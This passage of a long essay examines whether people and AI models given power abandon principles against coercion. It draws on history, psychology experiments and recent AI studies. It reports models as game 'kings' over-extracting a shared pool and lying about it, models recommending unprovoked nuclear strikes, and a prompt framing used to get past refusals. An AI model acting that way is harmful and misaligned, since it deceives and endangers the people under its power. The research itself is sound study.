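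His opponents, including the lawyer Hans-Christian Ströbele, wanted the bombing to stop at once. They said the war broke international law and was killing civilians. They also pointed out that it had not protected the Kosovo Albanians, since Serbian forces had driven out hundreds of thousands of them after the bombing started. The leadership proposed a temporary pause instead, which let delegates express unease without bringing down the government. The proposal won by 444 to 318. NATO did not pause, and the bombing ended in June, after Milošević agreed to withdraw his forces.

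Fischer's argument is a version of the claim that power creates a duty to use force, and Srebrenica made it hard to dismiss. His opponents' best reply was about the results of the bombing. It killed about 500 civilians, and the expulsions got much worse during it, but most of the refugees went home within weeks of the Serbian withdrawal. It is still difficult to say who was right, partly because nobody knows what Milošević would have done if NATO had stayed out.

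The Greens also had a reason to agree that was unrelated to Kosovo, since voting for an immediate halt would probably have ended the coalition and their first chance to govern. The 318 delegates who lost the vote were prepared to risk that, much as the Pennsylvania Quakers had been in 1756. In 2002 the party adopted a new programme accepting that lawful force could not always be ruled out. This was at least honest, because the party rewrote its principle to match what it had done.

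### Sorting the cases

Some of these people fit more than one of the five outcomes, usually at different times or towards different victims.

| Holder | Principle before the test | What they did | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashoka | No more wars of conquest | Stopped conquering, but kept Kalinga, the army and executions | Kept a narrow principle and the power |
| Augustine | Persuasion only in religion | Defended fines and exile, which the emperor imposed | Abandoned it and relied on others to coerce |
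| Pennsylvania Quakers, 1693–1755 | No part in war | Voted money that others spent on war | Passed the coercing to others |
| Pennsylvania Quakers who resigned in 1756 | No part in war | Left the assembly | Gave up the power |
| Rhode Island Quakers | No part in war | Exempted objectors and helped fight the war | Reinterpreted it |
| Nehru | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Invaded Goa and called it a response to aggression | Reinterpreted it |
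| Kaunda | Gandhian non-violence | Sent troops against the Lumpa Church and later defended armed struggle | Abandoned it |
| German Greens | Non-violence, except in self-defence | Backed the bombing to protect others | Reinterpreted it |

Only Ashoka kept both his principle and his power, and his principle still allowed him to use considerable coercion against his own subjects. Nobody in the table governed by the absolute form of non-violence. These cases are too selective to show that believers in non-violence nearly always give way. They are famous because something dramatic happened in them, and few historians would have written about a pacifist mayor who served for ten quiet years. Voters may also reject the firmest pacifists before they reach office.

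A hand-picked set of cases can establish that certain things happen at all. People have voted for gunpowder under another name and dated an aggression back to 1510. Restraint is also possible, since Ashoka stopped conquering and the Quakers eventually freed their slaves. The cases give a little evidence about motives too. Augustine, Kaunda and Fischer all said they supported force to protect or help other people. They may have had other reasons, but none of them had to renounce kindness to justify coercion.

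All of these rulers had rivals, so none had overwhelming power. The cases may therefore make power look worse than it is. Pennsylvania would not have needed gunpowder without the French, and Kaunda might have been more patient if he had not feared that his new country would fall apart.

But rivals also held these people back. Nehru had to consider other governments' opinions, Kaunda eventually had to face voters, and the Greens had to persuade their own members. The force also often fell on people who had little chance of winning. Ashoka spared foreign kings and threatened forest peoples. Nehru fought for Goa, where he had a huge advantage, but did not try to take the rest of Kashmir from Pakistan. The Lumpa villagers had spears, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. If believers in non-violence turned to force mainly because they feared rivals, we would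 expect them to use it mostly against dangerous enemies.

This pattern has a more innocent explanation. Even a reluctant ruler will avoid a war he expects to lose and fight only where force can achieve something. On that reading, the victims' weakness does not show that he was eager to coerce them. The explanation would still be bad news for people living under overwhelming power, because force could then succeed against anyone.

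## Experiments on people given power

Kenneth Kaunda preached non-violence before he governed Zambia and defended armed struggle afterwards, but nobody can know what he would have believed if he had never held office. An experimenter can give power to people chosen at random and compare them with people who didn't get it.

Most writing on the subject starts with Lord Acton's remark that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". He made it in an 1887 letter to Mandell Creighton, a historian he thought had judged the popes too gently. People use the remark to make different claims. One is that power changes people, so that someone who hated coercion comes to mind it less. Another is that power reveals what people were always like, because they no longer have to fear the consequences. A third is that unscrupulous people are more likely to gain power.

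Ordinary records rarely show whether power corrupts people. In *Corruptions of power?*, the Australian social scientist Brian Martin mentions a 1959 book in which Pitirim Sorokin and Walter Lunden reported that government and business leaders were much more likely than the average citizen to commit serious crimes. Power might have corrupted these leaders, or it might have let them get away with things they had always been willing to do, or criminals might be good at getting to the top.

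### Why power might change a sincere person

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, suggested how evolution could have made people prone to being corrupted by power. An ancestral chief who used his position to take extra wives and feed his own children better would have left more descendants. But a challenger who announced this plan would have found no supporters, and people don't lie well enough to hide such plans reliably. Evolution might therefore have favoured men who honestly believed that the current chief was corrupt and that the tribe needed to overthrow him. They would start to enjoy power only after gaining it. The new chief would then come to believe that he deserved a reward for his trouble and that his children deserved more than other people's.

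On this account, a reformer's sincerity is no evidence of how he will behave later. He would pass a lie detector test because he is unaware of the type-shift problem arising within him.

Yudkowsky thought the temptation could be resisted. He described imagining a one-sided article about a journalist who had treated him unfairly, and feeling a rush of pleasure at the thought that nobody could stop him. He recognised the feeling, and it passed in a few minutes. But he thought that someone who had resisted such a temptation should not conclude that he could safely rule, and he admired Washington for refusing a crown rather than for ruling well.

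Yudkowsky accepted that people might call his account a just-so story, and he also raised a more serious problem. Men in hunter-gatherer bands seem to stop anyone from getting far above the rest, so there may have been few chiefs with much power to abuse. Other critics pointed out that some tyrants did not need power to corrupt them. Long before he could order anyone's death, Stalin may have thought that communism was worth killing for. Petty officials also bully people, but they might do it because they are bored or discover that they can get away with it, without any special instinct.

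The account shows how a sincere person could change, but not how often or by how much. In *Does power corrupt?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, says she suspects that "the corrupt gain power" is a more robust pattern than power corrupting people. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. She thinks he was the same man before and after he made his billions. She allows that flattery can distort a powerful person's judgment, and that people may do harm while gaining power. But she can think of few clear cases of people who sought power to improve the world, and many of those people turned out fine.

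Cotra points out that the two patterns imply nearly opposite advice for a good person. If power corrupts, she should avoid it, but if bad people are just more likely to win it, she should compete with them. One of Cotra's readers replied that people don't know themselves well enough to compete for power safely. For example, a woman might think there is a 10% chance that she would misuse power. If people who would misuse it are five times as likely to win it as people who wouldn't, the chance that she will misuse it rises to about 36% if she wins it.

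### Managers and guards

Giving people power at random removes the effect of how people are selected for it. The psychologist David Kipnis did this in 1972 with 28 business students, who each managed workers in a simulated company. Half of the students had powers such as raising or cutting workers' pay and transferring them, while the rest could only use persuasion (MacLellan, 2013, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*). The managers with these powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence workers.

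The other 84% includes pay rises, which are offers, as well as pay cuts, which are threats, so it doesn't measure how often managers used coercion. The managers' opinions are more worrying. Those with power rated their workers lower and were more likely to think the workers made an effort because of something external, such as pay, rather than because they wanted to. Only 35% wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of the managers without power. Someone who comes to believe that people work only when he controls them will find it harder to keep a principle against controlling them.

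MacLellan, then an undergraduate, repeated the experiment with seven students. The four who had powers as managers sent 16 messages, only one of which threatened to cut a worker's pay. MacLellan suggested that norms of management had changed since 1972. But all four offered raises, which he did not count as using power, so his figure is not comparable with Kipnis's. Seven people are also far too few to show a trend, and three of them openly wondered whether the fictitious workers were real.

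The most famous study of this kind involved much clearer coercion. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a basement at Stanford University. The guards forced prisoners to do push-ups, kept them from using the toilet and made them sleep on concrete. Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. One guard had written in his diary before the experiment that he was a pacifist and could not imagine mistreating another living thing. By the fifth day he was trying to force food into a prisoner who refused to eat.

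That guard's diary is about as close as any experiment has come to testing whether a principle against coercion survives power, but the experiment is poor evidence about power. In 2019 the researcher Thibault Le Texier reported from the archives that Zimbardo's team had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, and in one recording a staff member urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. The guards may therefore have been obeying the experimenters. When the psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar prison for the BBC in 2001 without such coaching, the guards were uneasy about using their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them within a week.

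### Leaders who could take more

Later experimenters paid people real money and told them very little about how to behave. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly chose 162 students at a Swiss business school to lead other students in the room. Each leader made one anonymous decision about their own pay and their followers' pay. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could take 50 more points by reducing the follower's pay by 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some could also take 150 points by reducing their followers' pay by a total of 180.

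The chance that a leader would take one of these selfish options was 39% with one follower and no extra option. It rose to 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option and 78% with both.

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, and suggest that it makes breaking social norms psychologically easier. But their leaders could have behaved worse with more power even if their scruples stayed the same. A leader who would give up 80 points to avoid feeling guilty will refuse to break a norm for 50 points but will break it for 150. The leaders with three followers also did less harm to each one, because the loss of 60 was split three ways.

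In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues found signs that having more options made leaders act more selfishly, while having more followers weakened their principled moral reasoning. The second result is better evidence that power changes the person.

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) shows how much a powerful person's behavior can depend on what he thinks he is taking. The experiment put 280 American undergraduates into groups of four. In one game, each player had $10 and could put some of it into a group fund, which tripled it and shared it equally. In the other, the fund started with $120 and players could take money out, but kept only $1 of every $3 they removed. In some groups, everyone moved at the same time, as equals. In others, one player moved last, either as a "boss" with the same limits as everyone else or as a "king" who could take everything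 the others had left. Researchers have since given a version of this game to AI models.

The possible payoffs were the same in both games, but kings took an average of only $0.63 of what the others had contributed to the first fund, compared with $18.16 beyond an equal share of the second. The payoff formula implies that taking this extra $18.16 earned a king about $1.50 and cost each of the other three players about $4.50. Kings seem to have respected money that other players had given up much more than money that had belonged to everyone from the start. People who depend on a resource that nobody clearly owns may therefore be more exposed to this kind of taking. Groups with kings also earned less overall, partly because the other players contributed less when a king could take their contributions.

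Both experiments mainly tested selfishness, and neither measured coercion in the sense used here. The leaders and kings took money from people who couldn't stop them, but they didn't force anyone to do anything.

These experiments also can't show whether total power is worse than partial power. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can normally reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Michel Handgraaf and colleagues varied the recipient's power in *Less power or powerless?* (2008). Proposers offered less as the recipient's power fell, but offered more again when the recipient was completely powerless, apparently because they began to feel responsible for someone who had no defence.

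Hume expected something like this when he wrote that humanity would oblige us to treat weaker creatures gently. The result gives some reason to hope that overwhelming power is not simply a more dangerous version of ordinary power. That hope is limited, because the followers in Bendahan's experiment were also completely powerless, and many leaders still took their money.

### People who only felt powerful

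Many psychologists have prompted their subjects to feel powerful without giving them any power. Some of the best evidence that power reveals character comes from this method. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues used it in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured people's moral identity by asking how important it was to their sense of self to be caring, fair, generous and so on. Some of the 102 undergraduates in the study then wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, while others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their odds in a $100 lottery, but if the group took too much, nobody could win.

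According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who remembered being powerful, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took 5.5. DeCelles and colleagues also surveyed 173 working adults and found a similar pattern in how often they admitted cheating their employers.

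An earlier experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues, which MacLellan summarises, fits this result. They asked people to divide work between themselves and someone absent. People who saw relationships as exchanges gave the other person more work, while those who felt responsible for others' needs took on more themselves. In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) suggest that such differences arise because power frees people to express themselves, so their traits matter more.

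If this is right, a sincere opponent of coercion should become more reliable as he gains power. But the difference in the lottery experiment was about two points out of ten, and nobody had real control over anyone else. When Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real control over pay, honesty offered much less protection. In their second experiment, leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty took less at the start, but extra power made them more selfish too.

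Prompts are also a weak substitute for power because remembering power is different from having it, and the prompts may hint at what the experimenter expects. Some researchers had people adopt expansive poses instead of writing essays. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that the poses raised testosterone and made people take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the study with 200 people in 2015, the poses made people say they felt more powerful but did not change their hormones or their choices.

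Fraud is also a problem in some of the literature. A well-known 2010 paper reported that power makes people strict with others and lenient with themselves, but its co-authors include Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data in dozens of other studies. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* warns readers to check papers that Stapel co-wrote, and the 2010 paper should carry no weight without independent support.

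Trevor Foulk and colleagues, who describe their work for LSE, studied 108 managers outside the laboratory for ten workdays and prompted them to feel powerful on half of the days. The managers reported treating people more abusively on the days they were prompted. Lacking power may also make people behave worse. According to *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, people with less power tell more lies to make themselves look good.

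Most of this research is about selfishness or rudeness, but certainty may be a greater danger for a conscientious ruler. In *Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace*, Scott Wiltermuth and Francis Flynn argue that feeling powerful makes right and wrong seem clearer, and that people who see less ambiguity punish wrongdoers more severely. Such a ruler could become more coercive without becoming greedier, because he would have fewer doubts about who deserved punishment.

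### Punishers nobody could punish

*Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024) came closer to measuring coercion, because its subjects could use penalties to make others contribute. Hoeft and Mill divided 384 people in Bonn into groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a group fund. Each token in the fund paid half a token to each of the four members, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each person earned the most by contributing nothing.

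The computer picked one member of each group at random to be the punisher for all 30 rounds. This person could see what each of the others had contributed, could take tokens from them at no cost, and could not be punished. Some punishers had just enough power to make free-riding unprofitable, while others could wipe out everyone else's earnings in every round. In half of the groups, the others could see what the punisher had contributed.

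Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when a punisher penalised someone who had contributed more than the punisher had. If the punisher put in 5 tokens and penalised someone who had put in 18, the abuse in that round was 13 tokens.

| Punisher's power | Could others see his contribution? | Punishers who abused their power at least once | Average abuse per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | No | 88% | 7.2 tokens |
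| Limited | Yes | 83% | 5.8 tokens |
| Total | No | 83% | 8.5 tokens |
| Total | Yes | 79% | 4.0 tokens |

This is the double standard that Stapel's paper described, and Hoeft and Mill found it without asking anyone to imagine having power. Overall, 83% of punishers abused their position at least once. Total power did not make this more common, but it made the abuse grow faster when the others could not see what the punisher contributed. Over the 30 rounds, abuse rose by about 2 tokens under limited power and 5 under total power. The punishers might have changed in character, or they might just have learned what they could get away with.

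Surprisingly, punishers with total power behaved better when the others could see what they contributed, even though the others could do nothing about it (bottom row of the table). Shame, guilt or a wish to look fair might explain this. The result suggests that fear of punishment isn't the only thing that restrains powerful people, and that openness may help even where nobody can enforce anything. Visibility did not clearly help when the punisher's power was limited, so the effect may not be reliable.

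The 83% figure counts only abusive punishers, so it does not measure how many people would coerce others. A punisher who demanded 18 tokens and contributed 18 himself still used threats to make others contribute, but he did not count as abusive. The remaining 17% include fair-minded enforcers like him and anyone who refused to punish at all, and only those who refused kept to anything like a non-coercion principle.

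Giving one person all the power to punish can also prevent some abuses. Fischer (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, compared groups with a single punisher to groups whose members could all punish each other, when nobody could be sure what the others had contributed. Having a single punisher eliminated the punishment of people who had cooperated but did not make the groups more cooperative.

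People may also get used to abuse. In *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025), Hoeft, Mill and Alexander Vostroknutov studied how people react to a punisher, with more than 280 participants according to the University of Mannheim (2025). Nearly everyone agreed that it was wrong for a punisher to demand more than he gave, but those who happened to have an abusive punisher judged this less harshly than those who did not. A ruler who slowly abandons his principles may therefore hear fewer complaints and mistake this for consent.

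### People who had stated a principle

In two experiments, researchers asked people what was right before giving them power. In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked students which pay option a responsible leader should choose, and only about 3% picked the selfish one. They told everyone the result, then made 168 of the students leaders for 15 rounds. After the fifth round, some of the leaders received two more followers, and after the tenth they also received the option to take 150 points.

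Among leaders who had said that the selfish option was wrong, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Most of the increase in selfish choices came after the 150-point option appeared, so it may again reflect a bigger temptation rather than a change of character. The effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone, which suggests that a person's existing traits also matter.

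More than half of the leaders who gained no extra power also broke their own rule. They had stated it in answer to a question and gave up nothing by doing so, and it probably mattered much less to them than non-violence did to a Quaker in 1756.

For a 2012 paper quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, the economists Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval asked people how to divide money fairly in several games, had them play for real money a week later, and then asked again. People changed their principles to fit what they had done, especially those who had behaved selfishly from a strong bargaining position. They could then believe that they had behaved fairly all along. Augustine's change of mind and India's description of Portugal as the aggressor in Goa may partly reflect the same habit.

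### Who has not been tested

Almost all of these subjects were students, and most of them held power for less than two hours. Hoeft and Mill's participants earned an average of €14.54. Low stakes could make people look worse than they are, since taking a few euros from a stranger does little harm, or better, since they had little to gain from abusing their power. The subjects also knew that the experimenter had given them their power and would soon take it back, and none of them could have kept it by force.

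The experimenters also didn't choose people because they opposed coercion. The pacifist guard at Stanford was there by chance, and Bendahan's students had a view about fair pay, not coercion. Experimenters could run a better test by recruiting people with a long record of non-violence, such as Quakers or conscientious objectors, and asking them weeks in advance what they counted as coercion. The participants could then play the punisher in Hoeft and Mill's experiment. The experimenter would record whether they refused to punish anyone, decided that small penalties didn't count as coercion, or let someone else impose the penalties.

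Committed opponents of coercion might easily resist the chance to make a few euros. They are more likely to use coercion to protect other people than to enrich themselves, so in another version, one group member could seize everyone else's earnings unless the punisher threatened him first.

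## Experiments on AI models given power

A volunteer who has played the punisher in Hoeft and Mill's game will still remember that role after returning to being an ordinary member. Researchers can avoid this problem by using AI language models, which are programs trained to produce text. They can start one copy of a model in a weak role and another in a strong role, change a single rule between them, and repeat the comparison as often as their budget allows. Because the copies start out identical, any difference in their behavior must come from the rule or from chance.

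Models are also worse subjects than people because they have no use for the money that human players take home. A model's aims in a game come from its training and from the prompt, the text that sets up the task. If the prompt includes an order to win, ruthless play may show only that the model follows orders.

### What models say they prefer

One way to find out whether a model objects to coercion is to ask what it would like to happen. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving $500,000, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They showed 23 models pairs of these events and had them answer "A" or "B" to say which they preferred. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

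From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each event. Their method gives every event *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ( [μ(*x*) – μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has an average value of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time.

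Mazeika and colleagues then scored each event by how much coercive and non-coercive power it would give the AI personally, and checked how these two scores correlated with each model's values. Models at all capability levels tended to favour events that gave them non-coercive power. More capable models were strongly averse to coercive power, although a few still favoured it.

This is encouraging if it carries over to behaviour, since the most capable models are the ones most likely to gain power. But the study counts power as coercive only if it requires physical force. A model with these values might turn down an army but gladly own every spring in a desert, which would let it coerce people by withholding water. A model's not wanting coercive power is also little evidence of how it would use that power, just as a leader's refusal of office is little evidence of how they would govern.

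Critics also object to the forced choice, because a model with no preference must still pick an option. The same study reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in some countries far above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that this pattern depended heavily on the format, and that GPT-4o mostly treated the lives as equal when the format allowed that answer. The paper did not re-examine the power scores, but those scores come from the same kind of forced choice, and from models dating from early 2025 or before.

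Mazeika and colleagues showed that two models' answers barely changed when the questions were translated, given typing errors or had their options relabelled. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, to test whether models act on their preferences. The most capable models named their highest-valued option a little over 60% of the time. This shows a loose connection between the models' preferences and their choices, but choosing which painting to save doesn't involve power over anyone.

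### Four players and a pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested behaviour directly by adapting the human experiment with bosses and kings. Four copies of a model share a pool that starts at $120. In each of up to twelve rounds, a player can take up to $30. Whatever the players leave then doubles, up to a limit of $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. A player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. The group can therefore take $60 every round, or $15 each, and the pool will return to $120.

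Among equals, all four players choose at the same time. As in the human experiment, a boss moves last under the same limit as his three workers, while a king moves last and can take everything his three peasants have left. In another version the king also tells the peasants how big the pool is, and he can lie. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table covers six of those models and gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

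| Model | Equals | Capped boss | Uncapped king | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the contrast most clearly. Its pool survived every run among equals and every run under a boss, but lasted an average of only 3.8 rounds under a king. As boss, GPT-5 took about $30 every round, the most the rules allowed. The pool survived because of that cap and because the workers took only about $9 each. Together they took about $57 a round, just under the $60 the pool could sustain.

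GPT-5's king took too much, but he took about the same share of what the others had left as the boss did (37.5% against 37.3%). In the first round he took $25.80 on average, less than the boss usually took. The peasants' behavior changed much more. GPT-5's workers exceeded a sustainable share in about 8% of their turns, while its peasants did so in 64%. The peasants reasoned that the king might take whatever they left, so they had better take it first. The king's power led to collapses in large part because of what he might do with it, which is close to the republican complaint about domination.

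GPT-4o-mini's king was greedy in a way that reduced its own earnings. In one run the peasants left $78, and the king took $72, earning $25.50 and destroying the pool. If it had taken $18, it would have earned $21 and the pool would have refilled. If the peasants had kept taking the same amounts, it could have earned $21 in each of the twelve rounds, or $252 in total. The model could work out sustainable amounts when Borah asked it to in a separate test, but as king it didn't look beyond the current round.

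So whether the pool survives or collapses may reflect how good the planning was. Thompson's patient superintelligence would also have kept the pool alive, without caring about the peasants. The last round helps distinguish patience from principle, because the king has no future income left to protect. GPT-4o's king usually took $20 or less for eleven rounds, then about $75 in the twelfth. It had held back earlier to protect its later income, and it explained that in the final month there was "no need to consider sustainability". Its peasants reasoned the same way.

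Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash had the best record as king. Its peasants took more than a sustainable share in every round, and the king made up for this by taking less. It exceeded its own share in only one of the twelve rounds, probably the last. But when it could lie about the pool, the pool lasted only three rounds.

Across six models, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low, so that the peasants would take less. The prompt told kings that the figure didn't have to be true and warned the peasants about this. The lies gave kings a larger share of the pool but did not clearly make it collapse sooner.

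Borah's prompts gave each player its payoff formula and told the king he had a "sovereign right" to take any amount, but they did not tell anyone to win. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters made almost no difference for GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, so these models were probably not acting out stories about wicked kings. Five runs is a small number, and the main experiment used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Gemini-3.1-Flash's five runs under a king gave identical results, so they provide little more evidence than one run.

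Borah also notes that GPT-4o's king took about as much in the first round as the human kings did. The comparison is weak because the humans played only once and had no later rounds to save for.

Like the human kings, an AI king who empties the pool exploits the peasants without coercing them. Borah's simulation, SovSim, is therefore evidence only about whether models take advantage of people who can't stop them.

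### An even split

Models look much kinder in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a sum, usually $10, to share with a powerless participant. Most models usually split it evenly, and when they didn't, they tended to give away more than half. Humans give about 28% on average. Only Qwen, a model from Alibaba, was often selfish.

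The results probably differ from SovSim's because the models were asked a different kind of question. Dividing $10 between two people has an obvious fair answer, which a model will have seen many times in training. In SovSim, the model is asked how much it would like to take and is shown a formula for its earnings. A real ruler's choices look more like those in SovSim, because nobody labels them as tests of fairness.

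Small changes in wording also affected the results. Several models became more generous when Einwiller and colleagues added the long standing instructions that some companies give their chatbots. One Gemini model gave away much more when the prompt called the money "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". A commitment to fairness that changes with the wording of the prompt gives little protection to the person on the other side.

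### Managers who can punish

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave models the power to impose penalties, which brings their experiment closer to coercion. The game is much like Hoeft and Mill's. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round, and each token put into a common fund returns 0.32 tokens to every agent. One agent, the manager, can see what each agent contributed and can spend up to ten tokens a round on punishment. Each token spent this way takes three from the target. The manager has a similar budget for rewards.

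An agent that contributes nothing saves 13.6 tokens compared with one that contributes everything. The manager can cancel this gain by spending five tokens, so it can deter two complete free-riders at once.

xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in only 16% of its turns when nobody was in charge, but in every turn under a manager. When Grok was the manager, it said little and relied on punishment, and its groups earned nearly as much as those run by Anthropic's Claude, generally the best manager.

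GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern. It contributed in 99.7% of its turns when nobody was forcing it to, but as a manager it rarely used its powers, and its groups did worse than most. It may have been reluctant to coerce, or it may just have been protecting its earnings, since punishing used up the manager's tokens and the prompt told every agent to maximise its own earnings. Either way, a model's behaviour as a subordinate was a poor guide to its behaviour as a manager.

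The experiment also varied the manager's pay and how visible its punishments were. When the job came with a salary of five tokens a round, three models that had never traded private favours for votes began to do so, and two others did it more, which left GPT-4o as the only model that never did. When an agent that lost tokens could not tell who had punished it or why, several models that had kept their promises began to break them, though only in 2% to 4% of cases.

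Elections did little to restrain managers. Groups made up of one model never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48. Managers stayed in office because the votes against them were split among several challengers, not because the managers were popular.

Seyedin and colleagues ran each version five times and report no measure of how much the results varied, so the smaller differences may be noise. Their main results cover cooperation, deals and broken promises. They do not count how often a manager punished someone who had contributed more than the manager had, which was Hoeft and Mill's measure of abuse, so the study does not show whether models abuse the power to punish more than people do.

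### A weapon only one side has

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) came closest to giving a model overwhelming power. The model advises Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. It reads a fixed history of nine rounds, then chooses one action for the tenth and final round, on a scale from doing nothing to launching nuclear weapons. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Launching them destroys Beta, wins the game immediately and cannot lead to retaliation.

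In one version, Alpha is losing and can win only by launching. In another, the two countries are level. In the third, Alpha holds 55% of the resource to Beta's 10% and will win whatever happens. Touchent ran each version 30 times with nine models in four languages. The table shows how often six of the models launched.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Already winning: English / Japanese |
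|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% / 97% | 88% / 97% | 79% / 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The other three models, from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, launched in at least 83% of runs in every version and language. The results in the column for a country that is already winning are the most disturbing, because Alpha gains nothing it needs by launching. The column for a losing country is a better test of principle, because Alpha loses the game if it doesn't launch. There, Claude Opus 4.6 refrained from launching in 10% of its English runs and 57% of its Japanese ones. In one Japanese answer, it called the launch a moral line and accepted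 defeat.

Japanese mainly affected models that already hesitated in English. Other languages could have the opposite effect. When it was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in about half of its English runs but in all of its French and Portuguese runs. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's stated preferences hardly changed in translation. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that stable answers to a questionnaire may not mean stable conduct.

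Touchent also told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With no instruction about language, it launched in 40%. Being told to think hard in English seems to have made Sonnet more aggressive, and thinking in Japanese mainly reversed that increase.

The prompt never mentions civilians or morality, but in 13 of the 30 English runs where Sonnet was already winning, its answer used words such as "genocide", "civilians" or "excessive". Sonnet launched in only one of those 13 runs (8%), compared with 11 of the other 17 (65%). This fits the idea that a model restrains itself when it notices victims. But Touchent chose the list of words after reading the answers, and a model that has decided against a launch will naturally call it excessive. Moral words did not always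 prevent a launch, either. In one English run where Alpha was losing, it called the question "moral, not strategic" and then launched.

The prompt tells the model that Alpha's leaders expect it "to WIN" and presents the scenario as an academic game. Touchent used this framing because several models refused to answer when asked openly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates are therefore a poor guide to how models would respond to an open request. They are better evidence of how easily someone could get around a refusal, which matters if the person giving the orders is the one with the power.

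This study also counts anything short of a launch as restraint. In the published examples, the restrained models chose full-scale conventional war, and none of them was following a principle of non-coercion.

### When the other side can strike back

All of Touchent's runs gave Alpha a monopoly, so they can't show how the same models would have behaved if Beta could retaliate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives a partial comparison. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, choosing their moves at the same time from a ladder of options from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

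The models often used nuclear weapons here, though they should have been careful if fear of retaliation were the main thing holding them back. Claude Sonnet 4 used battlefield nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a small concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly.

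GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious. It used nuclear weapons in only 17% of games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. It also reached all-out nuclear war twice, but only because a rule that simulated accidents escalated its choices further. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

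GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in the games without deadlines, while it still had a chance to recover, but its restraint disappeared when a deadline was about to make defeat final. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. GPT-5.2 also launched in every English run of Touchent's study, where its opponent was helpless and a summit was about to freeze the situation permanently. Either the opponent's helplessness or the summit deadline could have led it to launch.

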